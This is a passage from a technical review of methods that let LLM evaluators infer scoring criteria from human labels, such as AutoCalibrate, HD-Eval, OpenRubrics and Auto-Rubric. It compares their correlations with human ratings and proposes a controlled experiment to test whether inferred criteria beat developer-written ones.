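In step 3, the model receives the task description and the observations, but not the scored examples, and must list ten aspects to consider when measuring the overall quality of, say, text summarisation. It could do this from general knowledge, as it does when it writes criteria without any labels, so the most distinctive features of the raters' behaviour could easily get lost. For instance, SummEval's definition of fluency mentions capitalisation errors, but the raters evidently didn't penalise missing capitals much, since the chiropractor summary leaves "iowa" and "lamoni"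 in lower case and still scored 88.33. A rule about this leniency could only have come from the data, and none of the eight criteria resembles such a rule.

Inferring the task was also easier than it sounds, because the model only had to recognise it among the suggestions in its prompt. The prompt for step 2 lists ten possible tasks, including the four used in the experiments (summarisation, dialogue generation, data-to-text generation and story generation).

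The system still contains some developer-written criteria. Its prompt for the overall score defines 100 as "perfectly relevant, clear, and engaging" for every task, regardless of what the raters wanted. An editor who cared only about truth would have to rely on the demonstrations to counteract that definition.

None of this proves the criteria are generic. One could test this by reversing the scores, so that the worst summaries appear best, and running steps 1 to 4 again. If the model still listed accuracy and fluency as virtues, the scores would have contributed little to the criteria. Xu and colleagues instead replaced the inferred criteria with the benchmark's own, which tests whether the inferred ones are useful but not where they came from. Even a generic list could be part of an accurate evaluator, because the demonstrations also contain information about the raters.

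### AutoCalibrate: fitting the wording of one criterion

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from G-Eval's) gives the model a narrower job. In its method, AutoCalibrate, the developer supplies the task and names the criterion, such as fluency. The model, GPT-4, only has to work out how the raters applied the criterion, for example what distinguishes a score of 2 from a score of 4.

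The prompt contains the scored examples, and the model has to write a rule that would reproduce their scores. To get a variety of rules, a program draws many random samples of the labelled data. For summaries, the program drew four samples each of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 examples, and the model wrote three drafts per sample, or 60 drafts per criterion in total.

The evaluator then scores the labelled examples with every draft, and the program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the human ones. For each of these, it collects the outputs on which the evaluator and the raters disagreed most. The model sees a few of these disagreements and revises the draft, by changing a rule, adding one or making the wording clearer. Finally, the program picks the best version from all the drafts and revisions. In symbols, it looks for

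C* = argmax f(ŝ, s), over the candidate wordings C,

where ŝ and s are the evaluator's and the experts' scores on the criterion and f is a correlation coefficient. Active-Critic's search has the same form, but AutoCalibrate applies it to the criteria.

In one revision for Newsroom, the second collection of news summaries, the model changed the fluency criterion after seeing where its scores disagreed with the experts'. It added that a summary should use the right genre and format and should not, for instance, be a list of bullet points. Few people would think of this rule when defining fluency, though the Spearman correlation with the experts rose only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64.

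When the prompt named the quality to score but did not define it, GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.578 across Newsroom's four criteria. Adding the best unrevised draft criteria raised this to 0.614, and revision raised it to 0.638. On SummEval, the complete method raised the correlation from 0.493 to 0.529. Because the baseline prompt had no definition, these results show that a good definition helps, but not whether a person could have written one just as good.

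Choosing the best of at least 60 drafts also introduces a bias, because some will match the labelled examples partly by luck and the program is likely to pick one of those. Developers who use this method should therefore reserve some labels for the final test and not use them in drafting or selection.

Some drafts described good and bad summaries in general terms and others described each score from 1 to 5, but agreement did not differ significantly between the two styles. Shorter definitions tended to work better for fluency and coherence, and longer ones for informativeness and for detecting invented facts. This fits the evidence on developer-written criteria, where a long definition also added little for a familiar quality like fluency. Liu and colleagues also found that adding model-written evaluation steps, as in G-Eval, made no difference once the evaluator had the calibrated criteria.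 They attribute this to such steps mainly clarifying what the criterion means.

### HD-Eval: using labels to set the weights

The following year, much the same team took almost the opposite approach in *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), where the model writes the criteria without seeing any labels and the human scores determine how much each criterion counts. GPT-4 divides each task into up to four criteria, divides the important ones into up to four narrower criteria, and then repeats this step once. The evaluator scores each output from 0 to 5 on every criterion in the resulting tree.

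A small statistical model then learns to predict the experts' scores from the evaluator's. In the simplest version, linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the evaluator's scores. Suppose the evaluator gives the inaccurate guard summary 1 for accuracy, 4 for coverage and 5 for fluency, and gives the repetitive one 5, 4 and 2. The plain averages are close, at 3.3 and 3.7. If the experts' scores imply weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the predictions become 2.3 and 4.4. The criteria stay the same, but the weights now reflect that the experts care most about accuracy.

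The labels also determine which criteria in the tree HD-Eval divides further. To estimate a criterion's importance, a program shuffles its scores among the outputs and checks how much worse the predictions become. If they barely change, HD-Eval doesn't divide that criterion. This pruning saves effort, but it cannot find a criterion that the model never proposed. For example, HD-Eval can show that raters care more about accuracy than fluency, but it can't show that they dislike bullet points unless bullet points come up somewhere in the tree.

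On SummEval, Liu and colleagues learned the weights from 800 summaries, half of the data, and tested them on the other half. The table compares three evaluators by their average correlation with the experts' scores on SummEval and on SFHOT, a set of sentences generated from hotel data.

| | SummEval, Pearson | SummEval, Spearman | SFHOT, Pearson | SFHOT, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the tree | 0.538 | 0.513 | 0.436 | 0.364 |
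| HD-Eval, plain average | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.406 | 0.313 |
| HD-Eval, learned weighting | 0.617 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.432 |

These results come from a small neural network, which can combine the scores in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. On SummEval, learning the weights improved the Pearson correlation by 0.062 but the Spearman correlation by only 0.005. It mostly adjusted the evaluator's scores to the experts' scale and hardly changed the ranking of the summaries. On the hotel sentences, the learned weights were essential, because the plain average did worse than GPT-4 without the tree. With half as many labels, the Pearson correlation on SummEval fell only to 0.598.

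### OpenRubrics: what makes the preferred output better?

A preference pair gives the model something to compare an output with, which a score of 88.33 does not. Several methods therefore have the model identify what separates the preferred output from the rejected one. These methods are mainly used to build reward models, which judge outputs while another model is in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, observes that reward models with explicit rubrics differ mainly in how they obtain their criteria.

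In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model infers criteria in three steps. It first copies each explicit requirement, such as a word limit, from the request and labels it a hard rule. It then lists the specific reasons why the preferred output is better. Finally, it turns each reason into a general principle and removes every name, number and fact. "The preferred answer correctly states that Zeus is a myth" might become "the response is factually accurate". This makes the criteria easier to reuse, but it rules out criteria that name a fact to check, the kind that helped most in Farrow and colleagues' medical experiments.

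The model then judges the same pair again with the new rubric in its prompt, and the program discards the rubric if the model picks the wrong output. When the data rank more than two outputs, the program keeps a rubric only if the model uses it to judge at least half of the possible pairs correctly, and it then drops the pairs that the model got wrong.

Liu and colleagues use the surviving rubrics to train two small models. One learns to write a rubric from a request alone, and the other learns to judge two outputs with that rubric. The system therefore needs no labels for a new request, and whatever it has learned about people's preferences is in the models' weights. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The trained system wrote three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, and it rejected the longer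 answer. Two other reward models preferred that answer for its detail.

The trained 8-billion-parameter system judged an average of 70.1% of comparisons correctly across ten tests, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without the training. Because the training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, these figures don't show how much the rubrics improved.

Many of the preferences in the training data also come from machines. In UltraFeedback, one of the main sources, GPT-4 scored the outputs. Reward models ranked the scientific and medical answers, and programs checked whether outputs followed certain instructions. Rubrics derived from such labels describe the standards of those models and programs, which may differ from human standards.

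### Auto-Rubric: 70 pairs and a test for redundancy

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* that Auto-Rubric needs only 70 preference pairs, while OpenRubrics needs about 35,700 by their count. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that explain the preference. The evaluator then uses them to judge the pair. If it picks the wrong output, the model revises the criteria and the evaluator tries again, up to ten times.

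The result is a large pool of criteria with many near-duplicates. To choose among them, a program converts each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then looks for a set R that scores highly on a measure called the coding rate:

coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of the matrix E are the vectors of the chosen criteria, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The formula gives a higher value to sets whose vectors point in different directions.

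For example, if the vectors have length 1 and log is the natural logarithm, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 5 = 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at a right angle to the first, raises the rate to ½ log 9 = 1.10. Adding an exact copy instead leaves it at 0.80. If the set already contains the two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07.

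The program adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes negligible. It processed the pairs in batches of ten and stopped after the seventh batch, with about 60 criteria. The model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context. On RewardBench2, a test of how well evaluators recognise the better answer, the rubric raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 74.4% to 80.9%. Giving Qwen3-8B five preference pairs as demonstrations, without a rubric, lowered its accuracy to 72.6%.

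The coding rate does not depend on the labels, so a criterion that decides half of all comparisons has no advantage over one that decides a single unusual case, as long as both are distinctive. Selecting criteria by coding rate still worked better than choosing them at random, which lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's score on RewardBench2 by about three percentage points.

Checking each criterion against its own pair is a weaker test than it appears, and so is OpenRubrics' filter, because an evaluator that would choose the better answer without a rubric will also choose it with an irrelevant one. Qwen3-32B, for example, finds the better answer on RewardBench2 about 76% of the time with no rubric. When Xie and colleagues revised the criteria without checking them against the preference, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 82.0%, compared with 82.3% with the check, a difference no larger than the variation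 between repeated runs. The check mattered more on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where it raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1%.

Xie and colleagues also built one rubric from human preferences and another from GPT-4's. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 84.6% with the human-based rubric and 84.4% with the GPT-4-based one, and two stronger models showed gaps of about one point. Xie and colleagues see these small differences as a sign that the method is robust. But they also raise the same doubt as Active-Critic's eight criteria, because if it hardly matters whose preferences are used, the rubric may mostly contain standards that people and models share, or that the model would have proposed anyway. That is fine for judging general chatbot answers, but it gives someone whose raters have unusual standards little assurance that the rubric will reflect them.

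*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar procedure to multimodal outputs, and the judge is a model that can process images. It also groups the verified criteria into one rubric, which it uses for every prompt.

### Feedback-to-Rubrics: learning from comments in the margin

Unlike scores and preferences, written comments usually give a reason for a judgement. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a model writes an initial rubric from comments that reviewers attached to particular passages of a text. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, and how it differs from neighbouring criteria. It also includes sample passages with their comments.

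To test the rubric, a model uses it to predict what the reviewers wrote. For each passage, the model writes its own comment and records which criteria it used. A second prompt has a model compare this comment with the real one and score the match from 0 to 10, with reasons. The revising model receives all of this for each passage, so it can trace a poor prediction to a specific criterion. It may then add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates.

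The researchers tested this on nine tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average match was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric, and 4.93 after the full revision procedure. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first attempt to put the reviewers' standards into words. A system that looked up three similar past comments instead of using a rubric reached 3.97.

Only two of the tasks, reviews of research proposals and of essays, used comments from real feedback. For the other seven, a model generated the texts, and the researchers created comments from existing rubrics. The full method improved the match by about 0.6 points on the two real tasks and by about 2.4 points on the synthetic ones. On the research proposals, the gain of 0.42 was smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. Recovering a rubric is presumably easier when the comments were produced from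 one, because real reviewers are less systematic.

The experiment also simplifies the reviewers' job by always telling the model which passage to comment on, so the scores don't measure whether it would notice the same problems unprompted. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged how well the comments matched, so the scores depend on how it rates similarity.

### What each method needs and produces

The last column of the table shows where each method sets the relative importance of the criteria. Only HD-Eval uses human labels to set explicit weights. In most of the others, an evaluator model balances the criteria as it judges, and a developer can't look up how it did so.

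| Method | Kind of label | Number used | What it produces | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-Critic | One overall score per output | 400 for SummEval; it can run with 5 | Task description, 4 to 10 criteria, and 3 or 8 demonstrations | In the model's judgement when it gives the overall score |
| AutoCalibrate | Scores on one named criterion | 4 to 16 per draft, plus a labelled set for selection | A definition of that criterion | Not needed, as it scores one criterion at a time |
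| HD-Eval | Expert scores on the benchmark's criteria | 400 or 800 for SummEval | A tree of model-written criteria and a statistical model | In the statistical model, which learns them from the labels |
| OpenRubrics | Preference pairs or rankings, many from machines | About 35,700 pairs | A trained rubric writer and a trained judge | In the trained judge, which checks a hard rule first |
| Auto-Rubric | Preference pairs from people or GPT-4 | 70 pairs | One rubric with five headings and specific checks | In the evaluator's judgement when it compares two outputs |
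| Feedback-to-Rubrics | Comments on passages | 60% of the documents for learning, 20% for selection | Criteria with conditions, boundaries and examples | Not needed, as it predicts comments and gives no overall score |

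## Do inferred criteria match human ratings better than the developers' own?

Evaluators that infer their criteria usually match human ratings better than plain prompts do. But inferring criteria requires labelled examples, and labels can improve an evaluator in other ways. A higher correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't show that the inferred criteria are better than those a developer would write.

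### Active-Critic on four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues compared Active-Critic, which infers the task and the criteria and then searches for good demonstrations, with zero-shot prompts, which contain no labelled examples. The table covers the version of Active-Critic that scores every criterion before giving an overall score. Each figure is the mean of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the human overall scores. "Plain" means a zero-shot prompt that only asks the model for a score.

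| | GPT-4, Active-Critic | GPT-4, plain | GPT-3.5, Active-Critic | GPT-3.5, G-Eval | GPT-3.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.576 | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.431 | 0.377 |
| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | 0.725 | 0.605 | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Restaurant sentences (SFRES) | 0.293 | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.200 | 0.231 |
| Short stories (OpenMEVA) | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.422 | 0.300 | 0.373 |
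| **Average** | **0.529** | **0.466** | **0.478** | **0.362** | **0.372** |

Active-Critic did better with both models, but the size of the gain varied. With GPT-4 it gained 0.120 on dialogue but only 0.013 on restaurant sentences, where the Spearman correlation fell from 0.282 to 0.281.

G-Eval is a weaker baseline here than its reputation suggests, since it did slightly worse on average than the plain prompt. Part of the reason may be a mistake in its prompt. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that G-Eval's released prompt for fluency asks for a score from 1 to 3, while SummEval's raters used a scale from 1 to 5 and quite different criteria. In that paper's tests with ChatGPT, the mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings. If Xu and colleagues used the released prompt, some of G-Eval's deficit on SummEval comes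 from this mismatch, which a developer could fix by copying the raters' instructions.

The bigger problem is that Active-Critic, unlike the prompts it was compared with, had human scores to learn from. It used a quarter of each benchmark's scores, ranging from 90 dialogue responses to 400 summaries. An evaluator can learn from these scores how harsh the raters are, or what a middling output looks like, without adding any criteria.

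Labels helped in this way in two later experiments. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy, the library behind Active-Critic's search, to put labelled examples into an evaluator's prompt. The evaluator's average agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but the experiment had only 20 samples for training and 10 for testing. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) left the prompt unchanged and used a small number of labels to correct the evaluators' scores statistically. The corrected scores were better than the raw ones on every dataset, in accuracy and on two other measures.

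### Swapping in the benchmarks' own criteria

An ablation with the small model Orca2-13B comes closest to isolating the effect of the criteria. Xu and colleagues replaced the inferred criteria with each benchmark's own and kept the rest of Active-Critic, including the labels and the search for demonstrations. In another version, they removed the inferred task description. The last column shows the results of the plain prompt with the same model.

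| | Full Active-Critic | With the benchmark's criteria | Without a task description | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.479 |
| Dialogue | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.474 | 0.518 |
| Restaurant sentences | 0.279 | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| Short stories | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.352 | 0.436 |
| **Average** | **0.468** | **0.413** | **0.378** | **0.418** |

The inferred criteria matched human ratings better than the developers' own on all four benchmarks. Nearly half of the total gain came from the stories, where the difference was 0.102, compared with 0.027 to 0.053 on the other benchmarks.

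The comparison with the plain prompt makes this result harder to interpret. The version with the benchmark's criteria had all the labels and the selected demonstrations, yet on average it did no better than a prompt with neither, and on stories it did clearly worse. Perhaps the story benchmark's three criteria (fluency, creativity and coherence) leave out something its raters cared about, in which case the gain came from the inferred criteria. Or perhaps a 13-billion-parameter model performed badly with that particular combination of prompts. The ablation gives only one figure per version, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

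Removing the task description hurt results more than replacing the criteria did, and Xu and colleagues conclude that understanding what to evaluate matters most. They may be right, but a developer can supply that understanding by writing "This is a summary of a news article". The ablation compares an inferred description with no description, so it provides no evidence that inferring one is better than writing one. Removing the description probably also made the criteria worse, because Active-Critic includes it in the prompt used to generate them.

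### Where SummEval's overall score comes from

Xu and colleagues describe SummEval as including ratings of overall quality, but these are probably averages of the four criterion scores that Fabbri and colleagues collected from each expert. Both overall scores that Xu and colleagues print, 88.33 (for the chiropractor summary) and 91.67, fit this explanation.

An average of 12 ratings changes in steps of 1.67 points on a 100-point scale, and both scores are possible values of such an average. If each expert had given a single overall mark from 1 to 5, the steps would be 6.67 points, and the nearest possible values would be 86.67 and 93.33.

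If the overall score is the average of the four ratings, any gain from the inferred criteria on SummEval cannot have come from recovering a hidden fifth criterion. At most, the inferred criteria could have captured unwritten habits in how the experts gave the four ratings. For example, an expert might have tended to mark dull summaries down for relevance.

It also means that the inferred criteria were never compared with the natural baseline, which is to score the four written criteria and take the plain average, as the human score probably does. In the swapped version, Orca2-13B received the four criterion scores and then produced an overall score itself.

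Hidden criteria are a more plausible explanation for the gain on dialogue. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) lists overall quality as one of six separate human ratings in the Topical-Chat data, so the annotators could reward something outside the other five. The gain from inferred criteria was indeed larger on Topical-Chat (0.053) than on SummEval (0.036), but the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

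### More criteria, or the model's own wording?

Active-Critic inferred eight criteria for SummEval, twice as many as the benchmark has. More scores can help even if the extra criteria add nothing new, because some of the errors in them cancel out. Suppose that every criterion score has a correlation of r with the human overall score and of c with every other criterion score. The average of n criterion scores then has a correlation with the human score of

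r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

If c is 0.7, going from four criteria to eight multiplies the correlation by 1.025. In the ablation on SummEval, scoring with the benchmark's four criteria gave a Pearson correlation of 0.573, so eight equally good criteria would give about 0.587. The inferred criteria gave 0.630.

On restaurant sentences, the same calculation predicts an increase from 0.293 to 0.315 when going from two criteria to eight, close to the 0.324 that Active-Critic achieved. On stories, it predicts an increase from 0.418 to only 0.435 when going from three criteria to eight, far below the actual 0.526. These estimates are rough because the value of c is a guess, Active-Critic could choose anywhere from four to ten criteria, and the model does not literally average its scores. Still, they suggest that the number of criteria could explain most of the small gain on restaurant sentences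 but little of the large gain on stories.

Newer experiments also provide little evidence that longer lists are better. Roy and colleagues tested the same evaluators on preference pairs, using rubrics from several sources. The evaluators reached 68.2% accuracy both with a source that averaged 4 criteria and with one that averaged 26. Han and Kim split the benchmarks' definitions into lists of narrower requirements, which increases the number of items without changing the content. On SummEval, the Kendall correlation with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference that could be due to chance, and on Topical-Chat the Spearman correlation stayed at 0.730.

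Another possible explanation is that a model follows criteria better when they are in its own words. Han and Kim also tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the benchmarks' rubrics without seeing any human labels. They told it not to add new ideas. Five recent models, including Opus 5.5 itself and GPT-6 Luna, then scored the outputs. Their combined agreement with people was 0.501 on SummEval with either wording, and rose from 0.730 to 0.732 on Topical-Chat with the rewritten rubrics.

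For current models, rephrasing the criteria seems to do very little by itself. Han and Kim's 95% interval for the change on SummEval runs from −0.016 to 0.015. In Active-Critic's ablation, the inferred criteria raised the Kendall correlation on SummEval by 0.024. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Han and Kim measured agreement on each criterion, while Xu and colleagues measured it on the overall score. Orca2-13B, the model used in the ablation, may also be more sensitive to phrasing than current models are.

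Han and Kim's main experiment suggests why. They found the requirements on which the five models disagreed most and had Opus 5.5 clarify them, again without labels. On SummEval, this raised agreement among the models from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement with the experts did not improve (0.501 before and 0.494 after). An editor without labels can clarify an ambiguous requirement but cannot know which meaning the raters had in mind. Enough human labels could supply that information.

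### What five labels can establish

Xu and colleagues report that Active-Critic reaches a decent correlation with as few as five scored examples. Five examples may be enough to build a usable evaluator, but they provide very little evidence of which criteria the raters applied.

Suppose a criterion is unrelated to the raters' judgements and ranks five outputs at random. There are 5! = 120 possible rankings. With five items, Spearman's ρ equals 1 − Σd²/20, so ρ is 0.9 or more only when Σd² is 2 or less. Five rankings meet this condition, namely the raters' own order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. A single irrelevant criterion therefore has a 5/120 chance, or about 4%, of reaching a ρ of 0.9 or more.

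But a model doesn't propose just one criterion. Active-Critic's prompt asks for ten, and if all ten were irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would reach 0.9 is

1 − (115/120)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The chance rises to 0.58 if a strong negative correlation also counts, as it would if a model could infer either that raters prefer long summaries or that they prefer short ones. More labels quickly reduce this chance. With ten outputs, a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.9 less than once in a thousand tries, so the chance that at least one of ten criteria does so falls below 1%.

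Another difficulty is that real criteria are not independent. Engaging summaries tend to be fluent, so even if the raters cared only about fluency, engagement would probably look important too, based on five scores.

The 35% shows how easily five scores can appear to confirm a criterion that played no part in them. It is not Active-Critic's error rate, because Active-Critic never calculates a correlation for each criterion. This matters even when Active-Critic has hundreds of labels, because the model reads them five at a time. Xu and colleagues found that limiting Active-Critic to a single batch made very little difference on SummEval. They take this as a sign that the system can infer a task from limited data, but the same result would follow if the criteria came mostly from the model's general knowledge.

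A few labels can be very informative when the criterion is already known. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a model writes programs that grade search results for relevance. Giving it 16 human labels per topic raised Krippendorff's α by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the written guidelines don't specify where the human assessors drew the lines between grades. Four examples can help a lot in locating three boundaries on one scale, which is much easier than discovering what the scale should measure.

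### GER-Eval: do examples bring a model's criteria closer to people's?

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, examined how a model's criteria change when it sees examples. In their framework, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for four datasets: news summaries, summaries of biomedical articles, dialogue responses and chatbot answers. The models are now old. Each one worked from three different prompts:

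- the task description alone;
- the task description with three sample inputs, such as news articles;
- the same with one good and one bad output for each input, chosen by their human ratings.

GPT-4o then checked which of the resulting criteria matched an item on the dataset's human-written list. The table gives the share that matched, after removing duplicates.

| Model | Task alone | With inputs | With good and bad outputs |
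|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 59% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 75% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 77% | 65% |
| **Average** | **78%** | **70%** | **77%** |

Good and bad outputs raised the overlap a great deal for Llama and lowered it almost as much for GPT-4o, so on average they made no difference. The individual percentages are uncertain because each is based on only about 13 to 23 distinct criteria across all four datasets, and a few different decisions by GPT-4o could change one by ten points or more.

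Lower overlap with the human list does not necessarily mean the criteria are worse. When given examples, GPT-4o proposed creativity, humour and politeness for dialogue. None of these is on the human list, but the annotators may have rewarded them anyway. Overlap also doesn't account for omissions, so a model that proposed only coherence would score 100% on any dataset whose human list includes coherence.

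In GER-Eval, the six criteria that models named most often across all datasets and prompts were relevance, coherence, accuracy, engagement, clarity and conciseness. All six are among the eight that Active-Critic inferred from SummEval's scores, even though SummEval's own list lacks engagement. Two of GER-Eval's three prompts contained no human judgements, so Active-Critic's list looks much like what a model would have written without seeing any.

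Siro and colleagues also had the other models apply the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. They measured agreement between the models with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all graders give the same scores and close to 0 when the scores depend on the grader and not on the output. On dialogue, agreement was strong for Llama's criteria (0.73 to 0.81) and varied more for GPT-4o's, from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On the biomedical summaries, agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.19 across both models' criteria.

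That collapse has more to do with the task than with who wrote the criteria. Agreement was still only 0.10 to 0.31 when the models applied the human-written criteria to the biomedical summaries without demonstrations. Siro and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with these summaries because of the specialised knowledge involved.

GER-Eval reports correlations with human scores only for the human-written criteria, so it does not settle whether model-written criteria match human ratings better or worse than those do. Without demonstrations, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.81 on dialogue and −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. High agreement between models is no substitute for correlation with human scores, as Han and Kim's experiment on SummEval showed.

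### Closer tests from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence that labels can improve written criteria comes from *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed only the evaluators' scoring guide. For each labelled item, a reasoning model judged the output 16 times, and the researchers kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the human score. A model then turned the collected reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a description of each score.

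Four evaluators, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, applied the original guides and the new ones to eight rating tasks. The average Kendall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361 when DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning, and to 0.341 when the smaller gpt-oss-120b did. With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the correlation rose on every task. The largest gains were for how complex stories were (0.428 to 0.512), how engaging they were (0.303 to 0.380) and the quality of student essays (0.421 to 0.491). For the factual consistency of news summaries, the correlation rose only from 0.166 to 0.188.

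The guides for stories had the most room to improve. The original guide defined a complexity score of 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new guide adds that a story attempting several layers of ideas should count as more complex even if it doesn't fully succeed. Raters might follow such a rule without writing it down. Stories also showed the largest gain in Active-Critic's ablation.

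The experiment has two limitations. The developers still chose the qualities to rate, so the labels affected only how the guide explained those qualities, much as in AutoCalibrate. There was also no comparison with guides that a model had rewritten without labels, so some of the gain may come from more detailed instructions, whether or not they were based on labels. Han and Kim's rewrite without labels didn't help, which makes this less likely, but it was a lighter edit that was not allowed to add anything.

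The method may also miss the raters' most unusual standards. It drops any item for which the reasoning model fails to reach the human score in 16 attempts, and the raters may have scored those items by a rule that the model would not think of.

Roy and colleagues' experiment includes criteria written without labels. For each of four collections of preference pairs, several methods inferred criteria from 1,000 pairs, while another, AgentEval, had a model write criteria from a task description alone. Three evaluators then used each set of criteria to judge 3,000 other pairs from the same collection.

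| Source of the criteria | Preference pairs used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 1,000 | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, after checking directions | 1,000 | 68.6% |
| AgentEval | none | 68.2% |
| AutoRule | 1,000 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 1,000 | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 1,000 | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before checking directions | 1,000 | 65.0% |

The best inferred rubric beat the one written without labels by half a percentage point, and several inferred rubrics did no better or worse. PReMISE, the researchers' own method, at first selected criteria on which the two outputs in a pair often differed. Such criteria may not predict which output people prefer, since outputs may often differ in length even if people prefer the longer one only half the time. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred output usually scored higher raised accuracy by 3.6 points. So using labels to remove bad criteria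 can improve a list a lot and still leave it barely better than one written without labels.

These collections record fairly general preferences about chatbot answers, and a model can probably predict most of what matters in them. The comparison also includes no human-written rubric, so it provides no direct evidence about developers' criteria.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* compared explicit rules with bare examples, using the same human labels for both. Programs that applied the rules agreed with human assessors better than Claude Sonnet did when it graded lists of results with the labels in its prompt. The difference was 0.117 on one search collection and 0.037 on another. The paper suggests that the advantage came from turning labels into explicit rules. However, the graders also differed, since a program applied the rules and a language model used the examples.

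### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would keep the evaluator, the labels and the demonstrations the same and change only the criteria. It would use current models and compare four lists of similar length:

1. the instructions that the human raters received;
2. criteria inferred from the labelled examples;
3. criteria inferred from the same examples after shuffling their scores;
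4. criteria that a model writes from the task description alone.

Comparing the inferred criteria with the raters' instructions would answer the question directly. Giving the model the same texts with shuffled scores would show how much the real scores contributed.

The raters would need to give a separate overall score, which SummEval's raters did not, so that a hidden criterion could affect it. At least one group of raters should also have unusual standards, such as editors who strongly prefer very short summaries. Otherwise the model could do well by guessing what most people like.

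The test would also need many source texts. Han and Kim tested on 320 summaries from only 20 articles, and the 95% interval for the effect of their clarified rubric on agreement with the experts ran from −0.037 to 0.021. A real gain of 0.024, the size of Active-Critic's on SummEval, could easily go unnoticed in such a sample. Researchers should also repeat the inference several times, because a model may produce a different list of criteria on each run.

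None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here meets all these conditions. If criteria inferred from shuffled scores worked as well as those inferred from real ones, the labels would be useful for choosing demonstrations and calibrating scores, but not for finding out what the raters wanted.

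## How do expert-written, model-written and inferred criteria compare on hard cases?

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section had one list of human-written criteria for a whole dataset. RubricBench, from March 2026, has a separate expert-written list for each request, and its pairs of answers are hard to judge. It allows a much more direct comparison between expert criteria and criteria that models write or infer.

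### RubricBench: preference pairs chosen to mislead

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, took 1,147 preference pairs from three existing collections: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench2. They kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The request has several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
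- The rejected answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone.
- The verdict depends on following the reasoning in the answers, and models that explained their verdicts made at least two different kinds of error.

Two experts then independently wrote yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six, for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The experts saw only the request, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer people had preferred. They could include unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

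Each evaluator judged the pairs without criteria, with criteria it wrote from the request, and with the experts' criteria. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the preferred answer.

| Evaluator | No criteria | Its own criteria | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
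| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

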